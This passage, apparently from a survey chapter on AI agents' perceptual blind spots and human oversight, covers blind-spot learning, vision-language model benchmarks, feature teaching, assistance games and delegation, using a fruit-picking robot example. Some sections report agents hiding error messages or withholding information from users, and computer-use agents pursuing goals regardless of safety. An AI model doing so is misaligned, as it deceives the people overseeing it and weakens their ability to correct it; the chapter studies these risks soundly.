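A tester who can only watch what the robot does, without asking about its preferences or reward, can never be certain, because a robot that chose well once in a state might choose differently the next time. Brown and colleagues offer heuristics for choosing which states to test in this case. One is to test states where the person's best action is much better than the average action. Many of these tests are redundant, because several states are often important for the same reason.

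### Learning a map of blind spots

The principal can try to predict where the agent will fail instead of certifying it. This was the aim of Ramakrishnan and colleagues, whose simulated car had never encountered an ambulance. An adviser who sees the real world, which they call an oracle, gives the agent feedback on a limited number of situations, and the agent learns from this feedback which of its own states are dangerous. A state is a blind spot if the agent's usual action would be unacceptable in at least one of the real situations that look like that state to the agent.

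The feedback is noisy, partly because the oracle judges real situations but the agent can record the verdicts only under its own categories. The agent may receive both "acceptable" and "unacceptable" for what looks to it like the same street, and a dangerous state can look safe. One "unacceptable" proves a blind spot, but no number of "acceptable" verdicts proves that a state is safe, just as passing random tests doesn't prove a robot sound. If the agent learns by watching the oracle do the task, a second kind of noise makes safe states look dangerous, because the agent notes each moment when it would have acted differently and some of those differences are harmless.

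To combine the labels, the researchers use the Dawid–Skene algorithm, a standard way of estimating true answers from unreliable ones. It first averages the labels for each state. From these averages it estimates how common blind spots are and how often each kind of state receives a misleading label. It then uses those estimates to weight the labels and revise its answers, and repeats the process until the answers stop changing. When the oracle judges the agent's actions directly, the researchers add the rule that a safe state never receives an "unacceptable" label.

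A classifier then learns to predict blind spots in states the oracle never visited. Because blind spots are rare, a classifier could score well by labeling every state safe, so the researchers train it on extra copies of the blind-spot examples. They use held-out data to set the alarm threshold so that the proportion of states flagged is about the same as the proportion of blind spots in the training data. The classifier gives each state a probability of being a blind spot, which the agent can check while working and ask for help when it is high.

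This works only if blind spots correlate with something the agent can perceive, as ambulances do with large vehicles. The lidar picker's map would have a single entry, "fruit", marked as a blind spot. The map for the robot with the gripper would have two entries, "soft fruit" and "firm fruit". A strict farmer would mark both, because the robot picks some unripe soft fruit and leaves some ripe firm fruit. A more lenient farmer, who objects only to mistakes that lose her more than 1, would mark only the soft fruit, even though the robot makes mistakes slightly more often with firm fruit.

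Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested their method on two simple video games, with a computer program as the oracle. In Catcher, the agent moves a paddle to catch falling fruit. All the fruit was good in training, but in the "real" version some of the fruit on the right-hand side is bad, and the agent loses 100 points for being directly under a bad fruit. It cannot tell good fruit from bad. In FlappyBird, the agent steers a bird between pipes and cannot see whether they are copper or steel. It has learned to fly high, but it loses 100 points for doing so near certain copper pipes.

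The source of the feedback made a large difference. When a lenient oracle judged randomly chosen states in Catcher, the method scored about 0.83 on states it had seen, on a scale where 1 means finding every blind spot with no false alarms. When the oracle corrected the agent during play, the score was 0.64, and with demonstrations it was at most 0.21. An expert player moves away from bad fruit early, so its demonstrations hardly ever show what happens near it. Corrections cover the situations where the agent would actually go wrong, but someone has to watch it and step in.

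In FlappyBird with a lenient oracle, agents that used their maps to decide when to ask for help got these results:

| How the agent learned when to ask | Reward | Share of moves on which it asked |
|---|---|---|
| It never asks | −316 | 0% |
| Demonstrations, with each difference reviewed by the oracle | −373 | 5% |
| Demonstrations, with every difference treated as a warning | −186 | 23% |
| Corrections | −125 | 14% |
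| It always asks | 12.7 | 100% |

Reviewing the demonstrations made the results worse. The oracle confirmed that flying a little too high at the start was acceptable, so the agent did not ask there and then continued into danger that no demonstration had covered. The agent that treated every difference as a warning was wrong about many of them, but it asked early enough to avoid some of the crashes. Even the agent that learned from corrections did far worse than one that always asked. The researchers note that they gave missed dangers and needless questions equal weight, and that a lower threshold for asking would suit a task in which errors do more harm than questions.

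### Telling blindness from carelessness

An agent may err often because it cannot perceive something or because it is clumsy, and a new sensor can help only with the first problem. *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to infer from an agent's actions which features it is missing. The observer is separate from the agent and knows the true state of the world and the best action in each state.

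The method considers every combination of missing features *b* and noise level η, where η is the probability that the agent acts at random. For each combination, it works out how likely the observed actions *a*ᵢ would have been in the true states *s*ᵢ:

P(b, η | data) ∝ P(b) × P(η) × Πᵢ P(aᵢ | sᵢ, b, η).

The method calculates the last term by assuming that the agent fills in a value for whatever it cannot see and then does what would be best if that value were true. Suppose the farmer watches a robot pick five unripe fruits in a row. A colour-blind robot that assumes all fruit is ripe and acts at random 10% of the time does this with probability 0.95⁵ = 0.77. A robot with colour vision that acts at random 40% of the time picks an unripe fruit only one time in five, so it does this with probability 0.2⁵ = 0.0003. Five consistent mistakes therefore favour colour blindness over clumsiness by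 about 2,400 to 1. If the robot had picked only two of the five, clumsiness would have been the better explanation.

In one experiment, an agent moved around a 10 by 10 grid to collect green objects and avoid red ones. It could not tell the colours apart, treated every object as green, and acted at random 10% of the time. From 100 observed actions, the method assigned a 70% probability to the correct diagnosis, that the agent saw where the object was but not its colour. It was worse at estimating how often the agent acted at random, giving 40% as the most likely rate. The researchers still had to account for this randomness, because when they assumed a rate of 1% and the agent actually acted at random 30% of the time, the method wrongly attributed the random moves to additional blind spots.

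They also tried the method on people. Participants had two minutes to memorise a menu of three dishes and then prepared 25 dishes in a mock kitchen where nothing distinguished the salt from the sugar. About 24% of their actions were errors, but only 7% came from confusing salt with sugar. The method identified exactly the right pair of missing features only about 30% of the time, compared with 0.2% for guessing. When people make many unrelated mistakes, a mild blind spot and forgetfulness can explain the same record equally well.

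The model also can't attribute a failed matched pair to a difference in goals, because it assumes that the agent wants what the observer wants. An agent that can tell red from green but doesn't care about the difference would get the same diagnosis as a colour-blind one. The researchers acknowledge that it would be useful to separate ignorance of the objective from random error. An observer with access to the agent could do this by changing its reward.

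### What current vision-language models miss

A vision-language model takes in images and text and answers in text. Nobody can list all its features in advance, so matched and balanced tests are especially useful. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), Vo, Dang and colleagues showed five leading models images of familiar things with one detail changed, such as a bird with three legs or an Adidas shoe with four stripes. The models answered every question about the originals correctly, but averaged only 17% accuracy on counting questions about the altered images.

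Those models are now old. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter version with 554 matched pairs of images. The images in each pair differ only in the number of some part, such as a rabbit's ears. They tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, with extended reasoning switched off. Each question had four possible answers.

Models can take shortcuts from the flat picture as well as from familiar objects. Dan (2026), in *CueClash*, rendered simple scenes and asked true-or-false questions about their layout, such as whether a cube would fit between two other objects. A nearby cube can look wider in the picture than a distant gap that it would fit through. Measurements in the flat picture give the right answer to exactly half the questions, so a model that relies on them alone scores 50%.

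| Test | Accuracy when the shortcut works | Accuracy when it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Vo and colleagues, average of five models from 2025 | 100% | 17.05% |
| Alzahrani and colleagues, average of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| Same test, Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |
| Same test, people | 98.9% | 97.5% |
| Dan, GPT-5.5 on scenes of medium difficulty | 96.0% | 61.0% |

The rows do not measure progress from year to year, because the images and questions differ. GPT-5.5's 61% is less impressive than it looks, because guessing would score 50% on true-or-false questions and 25% on four-option questions. Across all difficulty levels, the gap between the two columns was 18 to 37 points for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, all at low reasoning effort. For two of the five kinds of question, the misleading cases were also harder in other ways. Without those two kinds, the gap was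 7 to 29 points. More reasoning narrowed but did not close the gap for GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 on the question of what fits.

Dan then gave the same three models the objects' coordinates on the ground and the definition of each relation, which is like telling the robot the colour of each fruit. They answered 99 to 100% of the questions correctly, so they can reason about the layout but do not reliably recover it from the picture. In two smaller open models, a simple classifier could determine the objects' positions from the internal states about as well as from exact measurements of the picture. The information about positions had therefore reached the language model, but much of it was lost in the maps these models drew.

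The counting errors also seem to come partly from models neglecting evidence they have. When the models miscounted in an altered image, 77% of their answers were the usual number for that object. Alzahrani and colleagues tried several ways to make the models look more closely. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points, and so did warning the models that some images had been altered. In the open models, increasing the network's attention to the relevant parts added 3.3 points without adding any information. These gains show that some evidence was available, but they recover only a small part of a 42-point drop. The rest might come from true blindness or from neglect that these methods didn't correct.

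A related test shows the model both images together. According to *VDiff-Bench* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash wrongly chose "no difference" for only 0.5% of changed pairs and GPT-5.4 for 5.2%, whereas smaller models did so for 25 to 43%. Changes in texture, noise or overall colour were the hardest for them. But showing two images side by side prompts the model to compare them, and an agent at work usually sees only one.

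Neither Alzahrani and colleagues nor Dan tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship, whose general scores are higher. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) compared it with five other systems across 55 benchmarks. Astra matched people at reading text and at spatial reasoning in two dimensions, but scored lower than people at telling similar things apart (86.1 against 96.5), counting (82.7 against 94.0), and microscope and pathology images (23.8 against 82). The tests are not paired, so a correct answer might still come from a shortcut, and the scores do not show how much lower Astra would score when the shortcut misleads.

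The evidence is thinner for agents that operate a computer. In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) found that nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, pursued goals regardless of context, safety or feasibility in 80.8% of cases on average. The test was not designed to distinguish agents that missed the relevant context from those that saw it and carried on, and newer models have replaced the ones it covered. *GUI-Primitives* (2026) tests perception more directly by asking models to locate items on a screen. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of those tested, succeeded 31 to 32% of the time. People scored 96.9%, but they only had to choose between two candidates, so the scores overstate how much better people are at the task.

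*EgoUseBench* (2026) compares agents on the same 30 tasks with and without a cue as their first-person context changes. With the cue, one model completed two more tasks, a second completed one more, and the third completed no more. These differences are too small to distinguish from chance. A principal who looked only at the first model's average would also have missed a loss of 20 percentage points on one half of the tasks and a gain of 33 on the other.

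Removing a whole sense is a cruder test. *CogArena* (2026) gave agents a set of psychological experiments on web pages, then repeated them with only the text and no screenshots. Scores fell by 48% on tasks that depended on images, but also by 40% on tasks that did not. On one task, spotting fraudulent messages, the score fell by 49% even though the text contained everything the agent needed. The agents evidently used the screenshots, but perhaps mainly to find their way around the page. Another task asked about movement that unfolded over many frames, but the agent received only one screenshot at each step, so its score does not measure how well it judges movement.

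## Can feedback and teaching close the gap?

Once the farmer knows her robot makes mistakes, she will try to correct it. Suppose the lidar robot learns its reward from her corrections and starts by leaving every fruit on the tree. She guides its arm to a ripe fruit and makes it pick. The robot then reaches for the next fruit, which is unripe, and she pulls the arm away. She means the same thing by both corrections, that the robot should pick only ripe fruit. But the robot can't tell the two fruits apart by their shape, so it seems to the robot that she first wanted fruit picked and then didn't.

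The robot might treat the contradiction as noise and learn nothing from it. Methods for learning from people usually allow for mistakes, so the robot could conclude that her hand slipped or that she doesn't much care either way.

The robot might also attribute the corrections to a feature that it does perceive. If the ripe fruit she corrected it on happened to hang high and the unripe one low, the rule "pick high fruit, leave low fruit" fits both corrections. But height is unrelated to ripeness across this orchard, so a robot that picks the upper half of the fruit earns 0.5 × (−0.20) = −0.10 per fruit, compared with 0 before she corrected it.

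Such coincidences are common. Suppose the lidar takes ten unrelated yes-or-no readings of each fruit, and each reading is equally likely to be yes or no. The chance that the two fruits differ on at least one reading is 99.9%. After ten corrections, the chance that at least one reading still fits them all by luck is only about 2%, although rules that combine several readings can keep fitting by luck for longer.

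### Noticing that no reward fits

In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues proposed that a robot should estimate whether any of its explanations fits a person's input, as well as which fits best. In their example, a person pushes a robot's arm down because she wants it to carry cups close to the table, but none of the preferences the robot considers involves distance from the table. Tracking its uncertainty doesn't help, because the robot only divides its belief among wrong answers.

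Their method uses a standard model of imperfect human choice, in which the probability of a correction rises exponentially with its reward:

P(correction | θ, β) ∝ exp(β × R_θ(correction)).

Here θ stands for the weights in the reward, and β measures how closely the person's behaviour follows that reward. If β is 0, she acts at random, and if it is very large, she almost always chooses the action with the highest reward. Designers usually fix β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues let the robot infer it together with θ, and they call β situational confidence. The robot infers a high β when some reward in its list explains the corrections well, and a low β, whatever θ is, when none does.

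Suppose the lidar robot considers only two possible rewards for picking a fruit, +1 and −1. Over ten typical corrections, the farmer guides the arm towards six ripe fruits and away from four unripe ones. The +1 reward fits better, and it predicts that she will guide the arm towards any given fruit with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β)). This probability equals 0.6 when β is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. A robot that could see colour could explain all ten corrections with a single rule, and its estimate of β would keep rising with each further correction.

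When β is low, the robot should learn little from the correction, or stop and ask for help. But a low β doesn't show what is wrong, because someone who jerks the arm carelessly produces the same low β as a careful person who values something the robot can't represent. The robot can also make the opposite error, as with the rule about height. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that it may explain a correction fairly well with the features it has and mistake a missing feature for slight noise. They expect this to happen more often when the robot considers a richer set of rewards. The only remedy they see is much more human input, because eventually no single reward will fit all of it. They tested the method on a seven-joint arm, using people's demonstrations and a user study of physical corrections, but only for planning movements and with few candidate features.

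### Teaching the missing feature

Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, argued that when a robot notices a gap, the person should teach it the missing feature directly, rather than give complete demonstrations of the task and leave the robot to infer the feature from raw sensor data. In their example, a robot carries a cup over a laptop and a person pushes its arm away. If β falls below a threshold, the robot asks for "feature traces". For each trace, the person places the robot's hand above the laptop, where the missing feature is strongest, and moves it away until she is comfortable with the distance. She doesn't have to define the feature or give it a number.

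A neural network then learns a function φ that gives each state *s* a value between 0 and 1. For two states on the same trace, with *s* earlier than *s*′, training raises the probability

P(s > s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′))).

The network thus learns that the feature declines along the trace, and using probabilities allows for errors from an unsteady hand. To put all the traces on the same scale, the method also treats all starting points as equal in the feature, and does the same for all end points. A trace of 20 states yields 190 pairs, so ten such traces yield 1,900, plus 90 comparisons between starting points and between end points. A few movements of the arm therefore provide a lot of training data.

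The robot adds the new feature to its reward with a weight of 0. It then returns to the original push, which it can now explain, and uses it to adjust the weight before planning a new path. It needs the push because a trace shows what the feature is but not how much it matters. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) classes feature traces as purely supplementary because using the learned feature requires another kind of feedback. In a later version of the method, described in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), the person can teach several features one at a time and then demonstrate the whole task to show how they combine.

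To test the first version, an expert taught a real robot arm six features, ranging from the height of its hand above the table to a rule about keeping away from a person, more strongly in front than at the side. The expert recorded 20 traces for each feature, or 40 for the two hardest, and the researchers compared what the network had learned with the true feature at 10,000 positions, many of them far from any trace. They also ran a user study in simulation with people new to the method. Overall, the method needed less human input than learning from complete demonstrations, and the rewards it learned generalised better to new situations.

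In these experiments, the robot's raw input already included the positions of its joints and of the objects around it, including the laptop. It lacked only a function that used these positions to compute whether it was too close to the laptop. Even so, the network picked up accidental correlations when it received both positions and orientations, so the researchers had to know which of the two was relevant to each feature and train the feature on that alone.

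The method can't help when no sensor carries the signal. Suppose the farmer lines up ten fruits from ripest to greenest and passes them in front of the lidar. Each produces the same reading, so the network has to give them all the same value, and every comparison stays at 50%. More traces would not change this. But if the robot has a gripper that measures pressure, and its software doesn't yet use the measurements, the same ten fruits could teach it to use softness. This would raise the farmer's harvest from 0 to 0.38 per fruit, still below the 0.60 of a robot with colour vision.

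Feature teaching can therefore improve a poor representation, but it cannot make up for a missing sensor. For instance, it might help an audio model that detects pain in a voice early in its processing but loses that information before making a decision.

### Which feature to teach next

If an agent lacks several features and each takes effort to teach, the principal has to decide which to teach first. Haug and colleagues propose a greedy rule. In each round, the teacher provides the feature that most reduces the teaching risk, their measure of how far her reward depends on what the learner can't observe. The learner then tries again to match her demonstration. For a human learner, providing a feature might mean pointing out something to watch for, and for a machine it might mean installing a sensor. The teacher has to choose from a fixed list, because otherwise she could provide the true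 reward as a single feature and finish in one step.

They tested the greedy rule on 100 random 20-by-20 grids, each with 70 teachable features. It did significantly better than choosing features at random, but slightly worse than a rule that simulated the learner's training with each remaining feature and chose the one that led to the best performance. The simulation rule took far longer to compute and requires the teacher to know how the learner learns. If she simulates the wrong learning algorithm, her predictions may be badly off, because two policies that look the same to the learner can differ greatly in true value. The greedy rule needs only the true reward weights and the learner's blind directions.

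In the five-cell world used earlier, a learner that sees only the middle cell can't tell the best policy from its mirror image. Seeing either end cell as well would lower its risk to 0.775, while seeing cell 2 or cell 4 would lower it only to 0.949. But any one of these four cells is enough to tell the two apart, because the policies visit it a different number of times. A teacher who could install a cheap sensor for cell 4 or an expensive one for cell 5 should therefore choose the cheap one, even though the greedy rule ranks it lower.

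### Features that the agent has but nobody taught well

In three robotics papers from 2026, the robot already has access to the relevant features, but the person's feedback doesn't make clear how to use them. For example, someone demonstrating how to carry a cup of coffee might concentrate on keeping it upright and pass a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell whether the distance was unimportant to her or she just wasn't thinking about it.

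Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, use this variation to detect neglected features. A feature's value tends to vary little between demonstrations when people attend to it, and widely when they neglect it. After a language model removes features that are irrelevant to the task, the robot compares the variation in each remaining feature with the variation produced by simulated demonstrators who did or did not care about it. The robot then tells the person which feature it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations with that feature in mind. When it learns from both sets, it gives more weight to the new demonstrations for that feature and to the old ones for everything else.

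In simulation, ten initial demonstrations neglected one or two of four features, and the robot could ask for up to five more. Asking about the features it had identified generally worked better than asking about random ones. The researchers then had 12 people guide a real arm under three conditions:

| What the robot did before asking for demonstrations | Change in reward score | Reported workload | Participants who preferred it |
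|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |
| Showed the movement it would currently make | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |
| Named the feature it was unsure about | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |

The score improved only when the robot named the feature, and the gain was small, at about 2% of the range between the worst and best movements. Workload and preference did not differ significantly. The gain also depended on how the robot weighted the demonstrations. With equal weights, the same demonstrations lowered the score by 0.017. When the researchers applied the special weighting to all three conditions, they no longer differed significantly. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from the robot knowing what people were attending to. The explanation also changed people's behaviour. Most of those who heard it reported emphasising the right feature, while those who watched the robot's planned movement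 often misidentified the problem. But the robot always named the correct feature, so the study did not test how people would respond to a wrong diagnosis.

Asking for more demonstrations puts the burden back on someone who has already struggled to give good ones. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a later paper by the same researchers, instead has the robot show the person two possible movements and ask which she prefers. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards its conclusions about the neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant features are worth about 0. Most of its uncertainty is then about the neglected features, so questions about them are the most informative.

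Across 20 simulated set-ups, this improved the reward score over the standard method by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions. In a study with 12 people, changing the robot's starting beliefs and telling people which feature to consider each improved the result significantly, and combining them worked better than either alone. The explanations also made the questions easier to answer and reduced the workload. In this study, as before, the robot was given the correct list of neglected features.

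The researchers compared these answers with the physical demonstrations that a different group of 12 people had given in the earlier study. The average score for physical demand was 3.8 for the answers and 31.7 for the demonstrations. Overall workload was also lower for the answers, at 17.4 compared with 24.2, but this difference was not significant.

Focusing people on one feature also has a disadvantage. In simulations with a single neglected feature, the benefit of the explanations peaked after a few questions and then declined. Someone who considers only the distance to a person reveals nothing about how to balance it against the distance to a laptop. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature. If the farmer answered only questions about which of two fruits is riper, a robot that could see colour would learn that ripe fruit is better, but not that she loses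 twice as much from an unripe fruit as she gains from a ripe one.

In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026), a person corrects a robot by changing the scene instead of the robot's movement. Dragging an arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the edge of the table, lengthens its path and alters its posture, and the person could have wanted any of these changes. With scene edits, the robot repeats the same movement while the person rearranges the objects until she finds the movement acceptable. Only the objects she moved can explain why it became acceptable, so the scenes before and after each edit form a kind of matched pair.

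The researchers, not users, created the feedback for these tests. In one scenario, a harmless cup stood next to a laptop that the robot had to avoid. When the feedback consisted of arm movements, none of the learning methods identified the laptop as the problem. When the feedback was moving the laptop away, one of the new models learned a rule close to the correct one, but feature expansive reward learning still failed to connect the feedback with the laptop. In another scenario, the robot had to avoid the laptop only when carrying an open cup. The older method had no input for whether a cup was open, so it learned the same rule for open and closed cups. Two of the new models made almost no errors with closed cups, but they relied on "open" labels that the researchers had entered by hand.

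None of these methods would help the lidar picker. It can't measure how much colour varies between the farmer's demonstrations. Two movements that differ only in the colour of the fruit look identical to it, so it would have no reason to ask her to choose between them. If she swapped a ripe fruit for an unripe one of the same shape, it would not detect the change.

### The principal as a sensor

The farmer can still tell the robot what it can't see. If she stands beside the tree and names the colour of each fruit, even the lidar robot can earn 0.60 per fruit, less the value of her time. A robot with the gripper can save some of that time by asking only when the answer is worth more than the time it takes her to give it. About 13% of soft fruit is unripe, and picking an unripe fruit loses her 2, so a question about a soft fruit is worth 80/620 × 2 = 0.26. About 16% of firm fruit is ripe, and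 leaving a ripe fruit misses a gain of 1, so a question about a firm fruit is worth 0.16.

| Cost of a question | Lidar only: best policy and result | With the gripper: best policy and result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Asks about every fruit, 0.50 | Asks about every fruit, 0.50 |
| 0.20 | Asks about every fruit, 0.40 | Asks about soft fruit only, 0.42 |
| 0.30 | Asks about every fruit, 0.30 | Never asks, 0.38 |

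When questions are cheap, the gripper adds nothing, because the robot does best to ask about every fruit. As questions become more expensive, a robot with the gripper asks fewer of them and keeps more of its earnings than one without it. To decide when to ask, the robot needs to know how often it errs with each kind of fruit, which a map of its blind spots is meant to show.

The farmer here sees everything that matters, but in practice each side often sees something the other doesn't. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) models this as a game in which a person and an assistant receive the same reward, but each observes only part of the situation. The reward depends on the state of the world, both players' actions and a parameter θ that only the person knows, so the assistant has to learn what she wants. The person has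 to act on limited information about what the assistant has done.

It seems natural that an assistant with the same goals would show her everything it can, and in one example from Emmons and colleagues, it does. The assistant tries to install some software and succeeds half the time. She then decides whether to run an experiment, which earns 1 if the installation worked and loses 2 if it failed, the same payoffs as picking ripe and unripe fruit. Without a log, running the experiment would earn 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 on average, so she doesn't run it and gets 0. If the assistant switches on logging, she runs the experiment only after a successful installation and earns 0.5 on average. However, Emmons and colleagues cite earlier work showing that training an assistant to win human approval can create an incentive to hide error messages.

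In another example, however, even an optimal assistant hides information. The person asks for a list of the available versions of a software package. The assistant knows which ones are compatible with the rest of her system, but it can't send her a message. It can only remove entries from the list. Suppose two of the five versions on the list are compatible. She succeeds 40% of the time if she chooses at random from the full list, and always succeeds if the assistant removes the three incompatible ones. Emmons and colleagues call this interference, because leaving the list alone would have given her strictly more information about what was available.

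This is consistent with the principle that extra information never makes a decision-maker worse off, because the assistant uses the missing entries to convey something it knows and she doesn't. If she knows that it always removes the incompatible versions, she learns more from the short list than she would from the full one. The researchers prove that there is always an optimal pair of strategies in which the assistant's policy as a whole does not reduce her information in this sense. They also prove that the assistant never needs to hide anything for this purpose if it can send her unlimited messages without penalty. Real messages take time to read, though, and people may misunderstand them.

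The assistant may also hide information to learn what the person wants. In another example, she chooses between two computers with the same kind of processor, and the assistant makes one look as if it has a different kind. The assistant learns from her choice which kind she prefers and can use this when it later chooses for her. If she could tell it her preference, it would not need to disguise the processor.

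Human error can also make more information less useful. Suppose someone must choose between two settings. The better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7, and the other is worth 0. A long manual reveals which setting is better and by how much, whereas a short summary reveals only which is better. In the model, people choose more reliably when they think more is at stake. With the summary, they expect the better setting to be worth 4, and they earn 3.93 on average. With the manual, they sometimes learn that the difference is only 1 and choose less reliably, so they earn 3.86 on average.

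Emmons and colleagues also simulated a choice between five products. The person and the assistant each knew about different attributes. An assistant with no information of its own only did harm by hiding products. Hiding poor options could help more when the assistant had more information that the person lacked, but hiding too many made no use of what the person knew about them. These results come from theory and simulation, and the researchers suggest testing the models of human choice with real people.

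Such hiding creates a problem for a principal who teaches by giving feedback, because she can correct only what she sees. She cannot tell from a shortened list whether the agent shortened it for her benefit or for a worse reason. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could disclose when they are hiding something and let users override this.

In these games, the person and the assistant want the same thing. If the agent has interests of its own, the principal may do better not to teach it. Suppose a human picker works at night for a fixed wage and carefully squeezes every fruit, because it has never occurred to him not to. The farmer gets 0.38 per fruit before wages. Teaching him to smell the fruit as well would raise this to 0.454. But explaining why the checks matter might make him realise that he could skip them when nobody is watching. If she then had to pay him a bonus of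 0.10 per fruit to stay careful, she would be left with 0.354, less than the 0.38 she gets without teaching him.

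## When is it worth delegating anyway?

Suppose the farmer has two fields of equal size. In the first, 95% of the fruit is ripe, and in the second only 30%. The payoffs are the same as before. She can see the fruit's colour and knows which field she is in, but if she handles a field herself, her time reduces her payoff by 0.20 per fruit. Her robot has only lidar and cannot perceive colour or tell which field it is in.

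| Who does the work | First field (95% ripe) | Second field (30% ripe) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The farmer does both | 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75 | 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 | 0.425 |
| The robot picks everything in both | 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85 | 0.30 − 1.40 = −1.10 | −0.125 |
| The robot picks the first, the farmer does the second | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.475 |

The robot would do very badly in the second field, and even in the first it picks every unripe fruit. But its mistakes in the first field cost the farmer less than her time would. If she replaces herself with the robot, she loses 2 for each unripe fruit and saves 0.20 on every fruit, so delegating pays in any field where less than 10% of the fruit is unripe.

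### Why the best robot can be a poor helper

An engineer who designed a lidar robot to perform best on its own at this farm would build a different one, which leaves every fruit on the tree. Across both fields, 62.5% of the fruit is ripe, so picking everything loses 0.125 per fruit, while leaving everything loses nothing. The farmer never uses this robot, because she earns more than 0 in both fields by herself.

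A robot with the gripper is a less extreme example. If its designer knows only the overall odds, the robot does best to pick the soft fruit and leave the firm fruit.

| Robot | First field | Second field | Working alone in both | With the farmer deciding where to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar, leaves everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.425 |
| Gripper, picks soft fruit | 0.835 | −0.01 | 0.413 | 0.468 |
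| Lidar, picks everything | 0.85 | −1.10 | −0.125 | 0.475 |

The lidar picker does worst on its own but helps the farmer most. The gripper robot is slightly too cautious in the first field, where even firm fruit is ripe 70% of the time and worth picking. The lidar picker lacks this caution and doesn't need it, because the farmer switches it on only in that field. Her decision to use it gives the designer information that the robot's sensors can't detect.

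By the definition of trust used so far, she can trust the picker in the first field, since she would also pick everything there if she knew only which field it was. But this depends on her sending the picker to the right field. If she mixes up the fields more than about one time in 13, she would do better to handle both herself. If she mixes them up more than about one time in 74, she should buy the gripper robot, which loses almost nothing in the second field.

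### Designing an agent for the cases it will get

Greenwood and colleagues built a general theory of such helpers, which they call algorithmic delegates. A delegate acts without anyone reviewing its choice. In their model, each situation *x* has a correct action f*(x), which is a number, and whoever acts incurs a loss equal to the squared difference between the action taken and f*(x). The person and the machine each have their own categories of situations they cannot tell apart.

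The person first observes her own category. She compares her average loss in that category with the machine's, and hands over the decision if the machine's is lower. The machine then observes its own category and takes the action that its designer chose for it. If *C* stands for one of the person's categories, and ℓ_H and ℓ_M for the average losses of the human and the machine there, the pair's expected loss is

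Σ P(C) × min{ℓ_H(C), ℓ_M(C)}.

Unlike the farmer's example, the basic model leaves out the value of the person's time, so she gains by delegating only when the machine observes something she doesn't. The farmer's robot observes nothing that she can't, and she would never use it if her time had no value. Greenwood and colleagues suggest that their model could include differences in skill by adjusting the losses, but they don't claim that their results would still hold.

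The paper illustrates the model with a grid of 16 equally likely situations. We can read it as an online shopping problem, where the correct action is the highest price the user should pay. The user knows which row she is in because she knows what she needs, and the agent knows the column because it follows the market.

| User's need | Market 1 | Market 2 | Market 3 | Market 4 | Loss if she decides | Loss with the agent that is best alone | Loss with the best delegate |
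|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 272 | 70 | 3.6 |
| B | 0 | 8 | 40 | 0 | 272 | 78 | 14.2 |
| C | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 590 | 1,049 |
| D | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 272 | 70 | 3.6 |

The agent that performs best alone offers the average of each column: 14, 12, 40 and 10. The best delegate ignores row C, where the right price is always 40 and the user needs no help. It averages the other three rows and offers 5.33, 2.67, 40 and 0. Working alone, the delegate would have a higher average loss than the other agent, 268 compared with 202. But the user delegates only rows A, B and D, so the pair's average loss is 5.3 with the delegate and 54.5 with the other agent.

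This advantage can be arbitrarily large. Suppose the person and the machine each observe one yes-or-no feature. In the person's first category, the correct action is 0 or 1, depending on what the machine observes, and in her second it is 0 or 100. A machine built to work alone compromises between 1 and 100 by choosing 50.5, which is badly wrong in both cases and gives the pair an average loss of about 613. A machine built only for the second category chooses 0 or 100 and is always right in that category, while the person guesses 0.5 in the first. Their average loss is then 1/8, and it stays at 1/8 if we replace 100 with a million. The farmer gains less from a better delegate because no single fruit can make or lose her very much.

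The theory also shows why a seller may build the wrong machine. Suppose the correct actions are 0 or 1 in the first category and −10 or 11 in the second. A machine that always chooses 0 or 1 is perfect in the first category. In the second its average loss is 100, but the person's own loss would be 110, so she uses the machine for everything, and the pair's average loss is 50. A machine built only for the second category would reduce the pair's loss to 1/8, but she would use it only half the time. A firm that earns money from each use would prefer to sell her the first machine. Greenwood and colleagues show that maximising use can make the result worse without limit.

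### How hard it is to find the best delegate

A designer who knows all the odds and the correct actions still has to decide which of the person's categories the machine should serve. In each of its own categories, the machine should then simply take the average correct action over the cases it will receive. Greenwood and colleagues prove that if the designer makes the best choice, the person will hand over exactly the categories the machine was built for. It generally makes sense to leave her the categories where the correct action hardly varies, because she can handle them well without the machine's information.

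For the farmer's two fields, the designer can check all four combinations. But someone who observes five yes-or-no features has 32 categories, which give about 4.3 billion combinations, and a sixth feature raises the number to about 18 billion billion.

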